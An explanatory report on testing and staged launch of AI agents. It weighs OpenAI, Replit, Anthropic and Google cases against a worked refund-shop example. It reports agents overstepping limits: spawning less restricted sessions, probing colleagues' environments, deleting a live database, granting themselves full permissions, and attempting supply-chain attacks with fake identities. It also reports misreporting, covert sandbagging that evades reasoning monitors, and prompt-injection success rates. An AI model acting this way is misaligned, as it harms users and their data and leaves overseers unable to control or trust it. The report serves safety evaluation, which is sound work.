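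The company paused internal access, rebuilt the safeguards and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, because staff had found that models became worse at this as runs grew longer. A new monitor reviews the whole trajectory and can pause a session until the user has examined it. Users also got a better view of the model's actions and the monitor's interventions. OpenAI says improvements on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use, which is some evidence that the tests measure the right things.

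OpenAI then recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and replayed them with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. These included:

- starting a second coding session with fewer restrictions than the task required;
- exploring other computing environments without a good reason, and trying unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees;
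- issuing a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on one machine, if the command hadn't timed out.

The last example doesn't fit well in a list of minor incidents, because if only a timeout prevented the damage, the same command could succeed next time. A shop shouldn't treat an attempted double payment as minor just because the bank was offline.

After the replay, OpenAI concluded that it could restore limited internal access. Several weeks after access resumed, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

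OpenAI gives no rates for the replay or the weeks that followed. Without the number of situations, unwanted actions caught, or sessions since, nobody outside the company can calculate an upper bound on the remaining failure rate. OpenAI notes that the model won't always repeat the same unwanted action in a replay, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. If no unwanted action is caught, the reason may be that the model never attempted one. The situations also came from known failures, so they provide little evidence about new kinds of failure.

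OpenAI has since adjusted the safeguards to interrupt users less often, and says this did not weaken them. The version now in use is therefore not exactly the one in the replay. Taken together, the evidence is adequate for restoring access to a small, monitored group, but it would be weak support for a wider release.

### Two deleted databases

Companies that build on other firms' agents have had failures with much simpler causes. One was the Replit incident, which Ng and colleagues list among their examples of false reports. In July 2025, a coding agent used by Jason Lemkin invented users and deleted a live database. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who build and sell business software. According to SaaStr, the deletion came nine days into building an app, and the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

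According to SaaStr, the biggest problem was that the development version of the app used the same database as the live one, which Lemkin's team had never suspected. Deleting data is an ordinary step when building an app, and it does no harm if the data is only a test copy. The team had also ordered a freeze on changes and repeated its instructions in eleven all-caps warnings. But Replit's platform couldn't enforce a freeze, so the freeze depended on the agent following instructions.

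Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told Lemkin he couldn't restore the data, but that he recovered it manually. When he asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had panicked on seeing empty query results. This explanation is weak evidence about the cause, for the same reason that an agent's report of success is weak evidence that it succeeded.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and, according to NDTV, promised a refund and an investigation. The company announced separate development and live databases, better tools for restoring data, and a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted they would enforce a freeze.

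Neither SaaStr nor Replit describes the tests Replit had run, so this isn't a clear case of every part passing. It is better evidence that a false assumption about a connection can cause a failure even when an agent has many careful instructions. Before launch, the refund agent's engineers could write a harmless marker record to the test database and check that it doesn't appear in the live one.

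Alexey Grigorev, who runs online courses in data engineering, lost his database even though he knew his tools well. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, and Grigorev gives a fuller account in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud services and keeps a file recording which ones exist. That file was missing from the new laptop, so Terraform began creating about a hundred services when he needed five or six.

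Grigorev stopped the process. He told the agent to delete only the new services and to show him a list first. Meanwhile, he packed the record of his live services into an archive on his old laptop and copied it across. The agent unpacked it into the working folder without his noticing, so Terraform was now using that record. The agent then suggested removing everything with a single command. He agreed, thinking only the unwanted services remained, and the command deleted the live database.

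The decisions seemed reasonable when he made them, but the file had changed since he set the limits on the clean-up. Grigorev knew that the system made a backup every night, but he didn't know that deleting the database would delete those backups too. A trial deletion of a test database would have shown this. Amazon, his cloud provider, still had a hidden copy and took about 24 hours to make it available. Grigorev blames his own process rather than Claude, and he now exports a separate backup every night.

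An approval at the shop could go out of date in the same way. Suppose a clerk approves a refund at 10:00, a colleague refunds the same customer by phone at 10:30, and the agent acts on the approval at 11:00. To prevent a second payment, the refund tool should check the order again immediately before it pays.

### When testing a limit alone is enough

An engineer might object that much of this testing is unnecessary. If the agent's database credential is read-only, the database will reject every change attempted with that credential, whatever the ticket contains and whichever model the shop uses. The engineer can test this in a few minutes without running the agent.

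Grigorev reaches a similar conclusion. He recalls a case where someone blocked one deletion command and the agent deleted the files another way. For serious systems, he recommends denying an agent in development any access to the live database, so that it doesn't matter which command it tries.

The objection is right for a narrow claim. Ng and colleagues call such controls structural, meaning they hold regardless of the model's behaviour. They say separately enforced controls can be combined if each one watches different events and the programs that verify results are independent of one another. A read-only credential and a cap on outgoing emails satisfy the first condition, because one governs database writes and the other messages. If both work, the shop can claim both limits without testing every combination of tickets. Controls that share events need the assumptions and guarantees described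 earlier. The shop's permission check and retry rule both act on refund requests, so separate tests couldn't rule out the double payment.

Whether a limit on an agent supports a claim depends on how the claim is worded. If engineers have tested that a credential is read-only, they can claim that the agent can't change an order with that credential. To claim that the agent can't change an order at all, they would also have to show that it has no other route, such as a second credential in a settings file or a tool with wider permissions. Even that wouldn't show that the agent can't harm a customer, because an agent with read-only access and an email tool can send one customer's address to another.

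The £50 limit guarantees only that no single refund above £50 goes out without a clerk's approval, but the customer with the broken lamp received £60 in two payments. A £50 cap on the total of unapproved refunds for an order would have stopped the second payment, provided the payment service counts payments still in progress. Even then, a fraudster with five orders could collect five refunds. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a payment recorded within budget does not show that the service charged no extra fees. Even a mathematical proof about a limit applies to a description of the system, so somebody has to check that the description matches the service that moves the money.

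A structural limit is useful because it can still hold after the agent changes. If the shop rewrites the agent's instructions or switches models, the credential still doesn't allow writes, so the old test remains good evidence. But the shop has to test the limit again if an engineer adds a tool or edits the permissions.

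## Why did OpenAI release GPT-6 Astra and hold back GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, even though its own tests had found the model's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On 28 September, according to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

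Both models improved in some ways and got worse in others. GPT-6 Astra stayed within its limits better than Sol, but its reasoning revealed less. GPT-6.1 Astra was reportedly more persistent, but worse at staying in scope and less honest about what it had done.

### How Astra behaved at a boundary

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attempting very hard security problems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra's system card describes several tests of whether a model respects a boundary when crossing it would help with the task. To measure the model itself, OpenAI ran these tests without the product's other safeguards.

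| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked command | Retrying or getting around a command that a reviewing model has refused | 5% | 0% |
| Warning | Looking for another way past a barrier such as an access error | 64% | 19% |
| Honeypot | Attacking a planted service that is not part of the assignment | 55.4% | 0% |

OpenAI built the blocked-command and warning tests after Astra finished training, so the model can't have learned those particular cases. Astra still continued despite nearly one in five warnings, although most of these situations had low stakes. On the honeypot test, Sol's rate is 48.2% in the launch announcement and 59.6% in an updated version of the test, while Astra's is zero each time. In a 9 September revision, OpenAI cautioned that Astra's result covers only two planted services and is weak evidence about other tasks.

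Astra also still overreached at times in ordinary work. In the replay of employees' coding tasks, it received fewer severe flags than Sol but was flagged more often for searching for credentials. In one case, a user asked for an hourly helper to watch for failing code checks and fix them. Astra gave the helper every available permission, turned off approval for individual actions, and scheduled it without asking.

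Astra also became better at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. It resisted 99.79% of OpenAI's automated attacks, compared with 96.23% for Sol, so attacks worked about one-eighteenth as often. The attacks came from GPT-Red, a system that OpenAI also uses to train its models against such attacks, so the score may overstate Astra's resistance. Gray Swan's outside test, which allowed for repeated attempts, is probably a better guide for the shop.

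### The effect of adding a reviewer

The reviewing model in the blocked-command test is part of a feature called Auto-review, which checks certain commands before they run outside the agent's sandbox and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives results with and without Auto-review on computer-use tasks that the company chose because models are prone to misbehave on them.

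| Model | Bad outcomes without Auto-review | Bad outcomes with Auto-review | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% | 75% |

Suppose an organisation had set a limit of 5% on this test. Sol would fail alone but pass with Auto-review, and Astra would pass either way. If the limit were 2%, only Astra with Auto-review would pass. Whether Sol is safe enough therefore depends on the system around it.

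The last column shows why an organisation can't assume that a safeguard measured on one model will work equally well on the next. Auto-review removed about 80% of Sol's bad outcomes. Astra's measured rate with Auto-review was 1.8%, nearly four times the roughly 0.5% that the same reduction would have produced. Perhaps Astra had already stopped making the obvious mistakes, and those that remained were also hard for a reviewer to recognise. The comparison assumes that nothing else in the setup changed when OpenAI added Auto-review.

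The system card reports a different test, in workplace applications such as email and sales software. The added protection in this test was a confirmation policy, which told the model when to pause and ask the user. The policy lowered Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and Astra's from 3.4% to 3.0%. The rate of unauthorised transactions, the category closest to refunds, fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. Astra's rate of leaking data did not improve. It was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. OpenAI made these tasks deliberately ambiguous, so the figures don't predict failure rates in ordinary use.

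Auto-review and the confirmation policy normally protect people using OpenAI's own products, Codex and ChatGPT Work. A shop that builds its own refund agent on Astra would need to provide equivalent checks. If it doesn't, the results without these protections may better reflect its situation, even though OpenAI describes testing without them as a research configuration that Codex users never encounter.

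### Reasoning that reveals less

OpenAI's monitors check a model's written reasoning along with its actions. The reasoning is useful because some misbehaviour looks innocent in the actions alone. A model that deliberately does badly in a test, which researchers call sandbagging, may give the same answers as one that can't do better.

Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning much better than earlier models. Researchers gave models a problem and an instruction about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was roughly 750 to 1,250 tokens (pieces of text) long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol. Astra also needs less written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that, without writing out any steps, Astra could solve half of the maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes. Sol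 could solve half of those that take a person just under 4 minutes.

These abilities helped Astra escape detection when testers told it to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor of the models' reasoning caught Astra less than 11% of the time and Sol almost every time. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none of this sandbagging by either model. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly.

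Monitors that also saw Astra's actions did much better on obvious attacks. In one test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the honeypot and told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra then wrote much less, and some successful attacks had no written reasoning. A monitor with access to the full record still caught every attack. Monitoring therefore remains useful against obviously harmful actions, but it is weak evidence that a model tried its best in a test.

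### The case for release

OpenAI gives two reasons for releasing Astra despite these findings: most of the evidence of evasion came from tests that had instructed the model to evade, and Astra behaved better than Sol in other tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment the company's "primary lever" against misbehaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer. The Safety Advisory Group reviewed the safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership judged them sufficient for a public launch.

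The argument is strongest where OpenAI judged Astra by its actions, because an attack on the honeypot is visible even if the model's reasoning reveals less. It is weaker where OpenAI relied on written reasoning to find misbehaviour, as in the coding replay. Both kinds of result are weaker evidence when a model recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 50.6% of samples at the highest effort setting.

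eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* sees a tension between Astra's better alignment results and its weaker monitorability, which matters more as models act with less supervision. OpenAI accepts part of this concern. It says it won't tolerate further decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. But the system card doesn't state the limit, so nobody outside can tell how close Astra came to it.

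The company also restricted the release in several ways:

- A limited set of organisations received Astra first, and paying ChatGPT users and developers followed over the next few days.
- Access was off by default for large organisations until an administrator enabled it.
- The standard version refused advanced security work, such as writing a demonstration attack for a known flaw.
- OpenAI added monitoring that could pause or end a task when it detected serious misbehaviour.

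Security work is another case where the same model has different permissions. Astra completed 2.4% of requests for demonstration attacks under the standard safeguards and 92% under the settings OpenAI offers to vetted defenders.

The monitoring runs alongside the agent and doesn't approve each action first, so harm can occur before it intervenes. Its coverage also depends on how a company connects to the model. In the Responses API, one of OpenAI's two main programming interfaces, some ways of sending requests prevent the monitor from linking them into a complete run or pausing the agent, though it can still alert the customer. OpenAI doesn't apply the monitoring in the other interface, Chat Completions, because Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time there. The shop's engineers would have to check which case applied before relying on automatic pauses.

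### The UK institute's simulated attacks

AISI had earlier compared two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. According to OpenAI, the institute had given the agents live internet access and disabled the safeguards that block dangerous security work. The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions outside the intended boundary while looking for a way in.

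AISI tested Astra in a fully simulated environment, where other language models generated the responses to its tool calls. Astra faced a difficult security challenge after earlier attempts had failed, and it had internet access that seemed to be on by accident. AISI was looking for supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that a target depends on. In some runs, Astra wrote malicious code for an open-source project outside its assignment, invented identities to deceive the project's developers, and made useful contributions first to win their trust.

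The counts below come from the system card, and the intervals are calculated from them.

| Instructions about internet access | Runs with the behaviour | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 60 of 499 | 12.0% | 9–15% |
| More explicitly ruled out | 2 of 500 | 0.4% | 0.05–1.4% |

A clearer instruction reduced the behaviour about thirtyfold. That helps organisations that write their limits down, but it also means Astra often failed to infer a limit that a sensible employee probably would have inferred. Astra also tried to ask for permission in 81% of cases, and sometimes continued after getting only an automated reply. If the refund agent emails a manager about an unusual payment, an out-of-office message should not count as approval.

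On 28 September, AISI published a post reporting that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain activity in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's report on the findings put the rate at 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. The gap between 12.0% and 29.2% is too large to be chance, so the two figures probably measure different things and shouldn't be used interchangeably. It is unclear why they differ. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the system card came out, and the later figure may reflect new scenarios or a different way of counting attacks.

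AISI ran these tests with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The results show what the model may attempt when those safeguards are absent or fail, but not how often a customer's copy of Astra would complete such an attack or whether the classifiers would stop it. A patient attacker's early contributions can be harmless, so the classifiers might not react until late. To estimate the risk in the released product, testers would need to repeat the scenarios with every safeguard switched on.

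The results are also uncertain because the test environment was simulated. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in them. The results are less worrying if Astra attacks only when it correctly believes its environment is simulated. But AISI points out that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going out of scope.

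*GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security company Socket, objects that OpenAI's launch announcement omitted independent findings that undercut its picture of a better-behaved model. The announcement says that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol. OpenAI did publish AISI's results in the accompanying system card, but Socket's criticism still seems fair, because a customer who read only the announcement would not learn that another test of whether Astra stays in scope had found 60 failures.

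### The model that OpenAI held back

The two decisions can now be compared directly.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| What improved | Staying in scope, honesty and resistance to hidden instructions | Persistence |
| What got worse | How much its reasoning reveals | Staying in scope and honesty about its actions |
| Published threshold for the decline | None | None |
| Decision | Release with restrictions | No public release in October |

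The most likely explanation is that OpenAI ranks one protection above the others. GPT-6 Astra weakened monitoring, which is an additional layer, but improved the main protection, which GPT-6.1 Astra then weakened. This is an inference, because OpenAI described the ranking when it released GPT-6 Astra but did not give it as the reason for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

Greater persistence also makes a weakness in scope more serious, as OpenAI's long-running model had already shown. If a persistent agent gets around a refused refund and then lies about what it did, a clerk is unlikely to notice.

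More safeguards might not have made GPT-6.1 Astra acceptable to release. Customers could use Sol, which had a failure rate of 22.0% on the computer-use test without Auto-review, but Sol is less capable. Astra was OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and the company has to assume that a successor could do at least as much damage in a single run. The same failure rate is therefore harder to accept in GPT-6.1 Astra. Auto-review also had a smaller effect on Astra, which is a reason not to assume that existing safeguards would make up for a new model's faults.

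OpenAI hasn't published a threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra missed a preset limit or managers looked at mixed results and decided against releasing it. They also can't tell how much worse it behaved than GPT-6 Astra. Because GPT-6 Astra never attacked the honeypot, a successor could attack it occasionally and still be far better than Sol. The decision shows that OpenAI was willing to delay a product over its behaviour, but another company couldn't copy the rule behind it.

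### Releases after the decision

On 29 September, a day after the report about GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that use GPT-6 Astra. Each agent has its own cloud computer and can work through email, Slack and other connected services. GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, but OpenAI tested it again with the new software around it.

In 100 runs, dots received 50,000 simulated emails, of which 16,600 contained attacks, and none of the attacks succeeded. This is a strong result, but emails in the same run are not independent, so it is safer to count each run as one trial. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of about 3% on the share of such runs with a successful attack.

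Long sequences of tasks caused more trouble. OpenAI gave dots an initial task, several related ones and a final task, and often changed what the agent could do without announcing the change. Moderate scope violations appeared in 8.6% of samples with five tasks in the middle and 19.7% with ten. OpenAI saw no severe violations. If every task carried the same risk, going from seven tasks to twelve would have raised the rate only to about 14%, so the risk per task may grow as work accumulates. The shop could reduce this risk by starting each ticket in a fresh session, so that permission given for one customer doesn't carry over to another.

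In October, OpenAI released a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Terra. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that the model has the protections built for Astra. According to OpenAI, it is also more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay in scope and to be honest about its limitations. GPT-6.1 Astra had reportedly become worse at both. But in the workplace tests without a confirmation policy, GPT-5.6 Terra had misaligned outcomes in 13.5% of cases, compared with 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra. Improving on GPT-5.6 Terra therefore doesn't establish that the new model behaves as well as GPT-6 Astra.

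OpenAI has since released a new version of the larger model. *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*, from the Turkish technology site Webtekno, reports the release of GPT-6.2 Astra to ChatGPT Work, Codex and developers. It compares the new price with that of GPT-6 Astra, which is consistent with GPT-6.1 Astra never having gone on sale. Early testers reported cleaner code and fewer rounds of revision, but neither improvement shows that OpenAI fixed the problems with scope and honesty. Checking that would require results for all three versions on the same tests that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

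## When does a partial pass justify a limited launch?

OpenAI limited who could use GPT-6 Astra and what it would do, and the shop can limit its refund agent similarly. If 300 live tickets produced no wrong payment but nobody has tested the agent on busy days or with lost replies, the shop can narrow the launch until its evidence supports the claim that the agent is safe within those limits. Safety then depends partly on the limits, so the shop has to test them too.

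| Restriction | Claim that still needs support | What to test about the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only tools, with a clerk doing the rest | The agent's drafts are accurate enough to help the clerk | Whether the credential refuses every change, and whether the agent has another route |
| A £50 spending cap | Wrong refunds are rare enough for the shop to afford | Whether the cap counts retries and payments in progress |
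| A clerk's approval for each refund | The clerk notices wrong proposals | How many planted errors the clerk catches |
| 50 tickets a day | The agent works for the customers in the trial | Whether the limit holds, and whether those tickets resemble the rest |
| Reversible actions only | Somebody will notice an error in time to undo it | Whether undoing works, and for how long |

### Stopping a run and undoing it

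Stopping a run halfway can itself cause an error. If someone switches the agent off after it has paid a customer but before it has sent the email, a clerk may see an unanswered ticket and pay again. Engineers should stop test runs at each of the four steps and check the payment records an hour later, because a request sent before the stop may still go through. The person on call at night should also try the switch without help from the engineer who built it.

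The shop can make refunds and emails reversible by holding them in a queue for an hour. To test this, engineers could queue 20 refunds in the supplier's test copy, cancel them all and confirm that no money moved. The delay is useful only if a person or a checking program looks at the queue within the hour.

### What a spending cap does

Let p be the highest failure rate that the tests haven't ruled out, N the number of tasks a day, and C the most that one bad run can cost. The highest average daily loss that remains possible is:

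p × N × C

The shop's 300 clean runs give a bound of 1%, so at full volume:

0.01 × 2,000 × £50 = £1,000 a day

0.01 × 2,000 × £500 = £10,000 a day

At 50 tickets a day with the £50 cap, the figure is £25. A manager can compare these amounts with the cost of a delay or of clerks' mistakes. The total also depends on how soon somebody notices the problem. If the shop checks its orders against the supplier's records once a month, a loss of £1,000 a day could grow to £30,000.

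C has to cover the whole run, including any second payment, as with the broken lamp. Raising the cap can also change p because larger refunds attract more fraud, so a 1% bound measured on small refunds may not hold for refunds of £500.

The result is an average, and it holds only if the test covered whatever causes failures. If a change at the supplier made every refund go wrong, the shop could still lose £100,000 in a day with a £50 cap on each run. A daily ceiling on total refunds would limit the loss at any failure rate, but it has to leave room for genuine refunds, so a shop that normally refunds £40,000 a day might need a ceiling of £45,000. This is a good reason to start small, because a trial with £1,000 of genuine refunds a day could have a ceiling of £1,200.

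### Why the calculation fails for leaks and deletions

C has no obvious value for a leak, because if the refund agent can search the customer database, one email could reveal a single address or 400,000 of them. At full volume, the 1% bound allows up to 20 leaks a day, and the first could expose every customer. The shop can't recover leaked information. Most of the harm falls on customers, and a voucher does little for one who is hiding from a violent former partner.

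Deleting records is similar if the same command can remove one order or the whole table. A separate backup, which Grigorev lacked, limits the loss to roughly the work since the last backup plus the hours needed for recovery, provided engineers have already restored data from it.

To limit a leak, the shop could restrict the order lookup to the order named in the ticket, so that a bad run exposes at most one customer. Even then, faster refunds don't justify exposing 20 customers a day. The shop would do better to let the agent send email only to the address on the order and to prevent it from deleting anything.

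### Anthropic's browser agent

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model read pages, click, and fill in forms using the user's existing logins. Anthropic began a pilot with 1,000 subscribers in August 2025, knowing that some prompt-injection attacks still worked.

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one case, Claude followed instructions to delete emails, without checking, because they came in an email posing as a message from the user's employer. The new safeguards stopped that attack. They also reduced the success rate of four browser-specific attack types, tested separately, from 35.7% to 0%.

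The pilot's restrictions limited what a successful attack could do. Users chose which sites Claude could access, and Claude asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. Anthropic blocked some kinds of site, including financial services, and sought testers whose work was not safety-critical. However, Anthropic ran its security tests in "autonomous mode", an experimental setting with fewer confirmations, so the 11.2% attack success rate doesn't measure how often a user would have noticed an attack and refused.

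| Date | Who had access | Test | Success before safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 123 cases in 29 scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | An adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% (Opus 4.5) | 1.4% |
| By late August 2026 | Every paid plan | Stronger attacks from professional testers | 3.8% (Opus 5) | 0% |

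The three rows don't measure steady progress, because Anthropic changed the test each time. When it widened access in November, Anthropic said that even a 1% success rate was a "meaningful risk". *Claude in Chrome is generally available* later reported results for Opus 4.5 against the stronger attacks. With the best safeguards of November 2025, Opus 4.5 failed 16.7% of the time, about twelve times the 1.4% in the earlier test. With the newer safeguards, the worst result among newer models was 0.3%, for Fable 5. All the successful attacks were in low-severity scenarios.

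VentureBeat reported another result in mid-2026, in which an adaptive attacker succeeded in 31.5% of attempts across 129 browser environments before safeguards were applied. A company with a 2% limit on successful attacks would have passed Opus 4.5 in November but rejected it on the later test. An attack success rate should therefore be reported with the test that produced it.

### Who takes the risk?

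Anthropic defended the pilot by arguing that internal tests can't reproduce the sites people visit, the requests they make, or the attacks they encounter. The 1.4% score on known attacks didn't carry over to stronger ones, which supports part of this argument. But it doesn't show that the pilot exposed the weakness. The stronger attacks in the later test came from professionals. Anthropic trains its models on attacks from automated systems, outside testers and real use, but didn't separate their contributions in its announcement.

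Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that agents of this kind should be released without completely reliable protection. The rate is the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of all browsing sessions that went wrong, but attackers can try repeatedly. A pilot with 1,000 users also gives them little reason to attack, so a pilot without incidents is weak evidence that the product will be safe with millions of users.

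The pilot's users had volunteered, but a hijacked agent could also forward or delete emails from people who had not. The shop has a bigger problem with consent, because customers who write in about a broken lamp haven't agreed to test an agent. It can tell them that an agent is handling their ticket, offer them a clerk instead, and correct payment errors quickly. Those steps seem fair enough for a late or wrong refund, but they would be a poor defence if the agent exposed somebody's address, so the shop should make that impossible before the limited launch.

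### How carefully do people review requests?

Requiring a person's approval is an effective restriction only if that person pays attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

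In the experiment, testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, but that alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of those requests are probably harmless. The experiment is stronger evidence of carelessness because every tester saw a command they should have refused.

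Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to make the automated check the default. The testers also weren't protecting their own code, and a clerk responsible for the shop's money might look more carefully than they did. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual.

Based on the published counts, these reviewers would also have added little to the automated check. The check missed 116 commands, and the reviewers caught six of those. Using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

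*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) suggests why reviewers miss so much. It examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make its effect clear; some involved both. For instance, a user who approves a request to run a short setup script may be authorising whatever code the script contains.

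In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a survey of people who work in software, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, and 76.6% said they took more care with requests to write, delete or gain wider permissions. These are self-reports, so they are weaker evidence than the experiment, but they fit another of Anthropic's figures. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some users may simply dislike the plan, but people do seem to engage more when a decision is infrequent and easy to understand.

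Reviewing the shop's 2,000 refunds for 30 seconds each would take nearly 17 hours of clerks' time a day. If the clerks caught only 13.6% of errors, about 17 of 20 wrong refunds would still go through, compared with two if they caught 90%. The shop can measure the clerks' catch rate by planting 40 wrong proposals among ordinary ones and blocking the planted payments. If the clerks caught 36, the estimated rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 76% to 97%.

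A clerk may approve "Refund £30 on this order" without knowing that the customer has already received £30. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues more generally that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. It also cites research showing that an agent may carry out a different action from the one a user approved. The clerk's screen should therefore show earlier refunds and payments in progress, and the payment service should reject any payment whose amount or account differs from what the clerk approved.

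Automated checks also make mistakes. In Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, the check missed 12% of a set of deliberately malicious attacks, and 7% after improvements. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated permission systems missed some agents that exceeded their authority under ambiguous instructions. The shop could run an automated check on every refund and send a clerk only large or unusual refunds and any second refund on an order. Anthropic likewise recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

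### Google's restricted release of Gemini 4 Argon

Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon mainly because it feared that users would misuse the model. The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that on 30 September 2026 the company withheld the model from the public and gave it to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. The US government also got early access.

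Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes the scheme through which the experts received the model. Google runs background checks on each organisation. The organisation may give access only to its own security teams, must track how employees use the model, and can't share or resell it. Mint's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Argon* adds that these defenders would get Argon without its usual cybersecurity restrictions.

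Google therefore gave a small group more power than ordinary customers would have, while Anthropic gave its pilot users a browser agent with extra limits. Google's approach needs evidence that the vetted organisations are trustworthy and can keep the model secure. These organisations' experience would reveal a lot about finding software flaws, but much less about how Argon behaves when an ordinary user opens a malicious email.

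Before widening access, Google planned to strengthen its protection against misuse and prompt injection, and its ability to stop the model during a task. Voice of Sikkim's *Google Gemini 4 Argon Unveiled* quotes Google product lead Tulsee Doshi as saying that starting this way "gives us more confidence". Two weeks later, Google opened the model to paying developers, businesses and subscribers, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. CoinGape's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities* reports a prompt-injection success rate of 0.7%, apparently with up to 15 attempts per attack, though its wording is unclear.

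Two weeks is enough time to finish a safeguard or fix a fault that many testers notice. It is a short time for finding rare failures, although thousands of Google's own developers had also been using the model. The press accounts list the safeguards Google was working on but include no score that Argon had to reach.

A company's definitions can also affect how closely it examines a limited release. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reported that Google's safety framework treats access for trusted partners as a "low-risk" restricted release, separate from public deployment. That may be reasonable for a vetted laboratory, but the shop's trial at 50 tickets a day should count as a launch because it affects whether real customers get their money.

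### Rules for widening access

The shop should write its rules for expansion before the trial starts, so that a good week's results can't influence them. The plan below keeps the £50 cap and counts the 300 clean runs the shop already has. Each of the first two stages lasts two weeks.

| Stage | Tickets a day | Clean runs before it starts | Failure rate not ruled out | Average daily loss not ruled out |
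|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 300 | 1% | £25 |
| Second | 500 | 1,000 | 0.3% | £75 |
| Full volume | 2,000 | 8,000 | 0.0375% | £37.50 |

A run counts as clean only when the supplier's records show the right payment and the period in which a late duplicate could appear has passed. The trial also has to include the conditions that worried the engineers. If two weeks pass without a busy day or a lost reply, they should create both in the test copy before moving on.

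The shop should change one thing at a time. When Anthropic made its browser agent generally available, it also let Claude act without approval for each step. If the shop expanded to 500 tickets and removed the clerk at the same time, it would struggle to tell which change caused a rise in errors.

The refund tool should shut off immediately if the agent pays the wrong account or pays a refund twice, because the same fault may affect the next customer. It should also shut off if the agent attempts a second payment and the payment service refuses it, since the fault is the same even though no money was lost. Before engineers turn the tool back on, they need to find the cause and replay the failed tickets, much as OpenAI replayed known failures before restoring internal access to its long-running model. If they change the agent, they need to restart the count.

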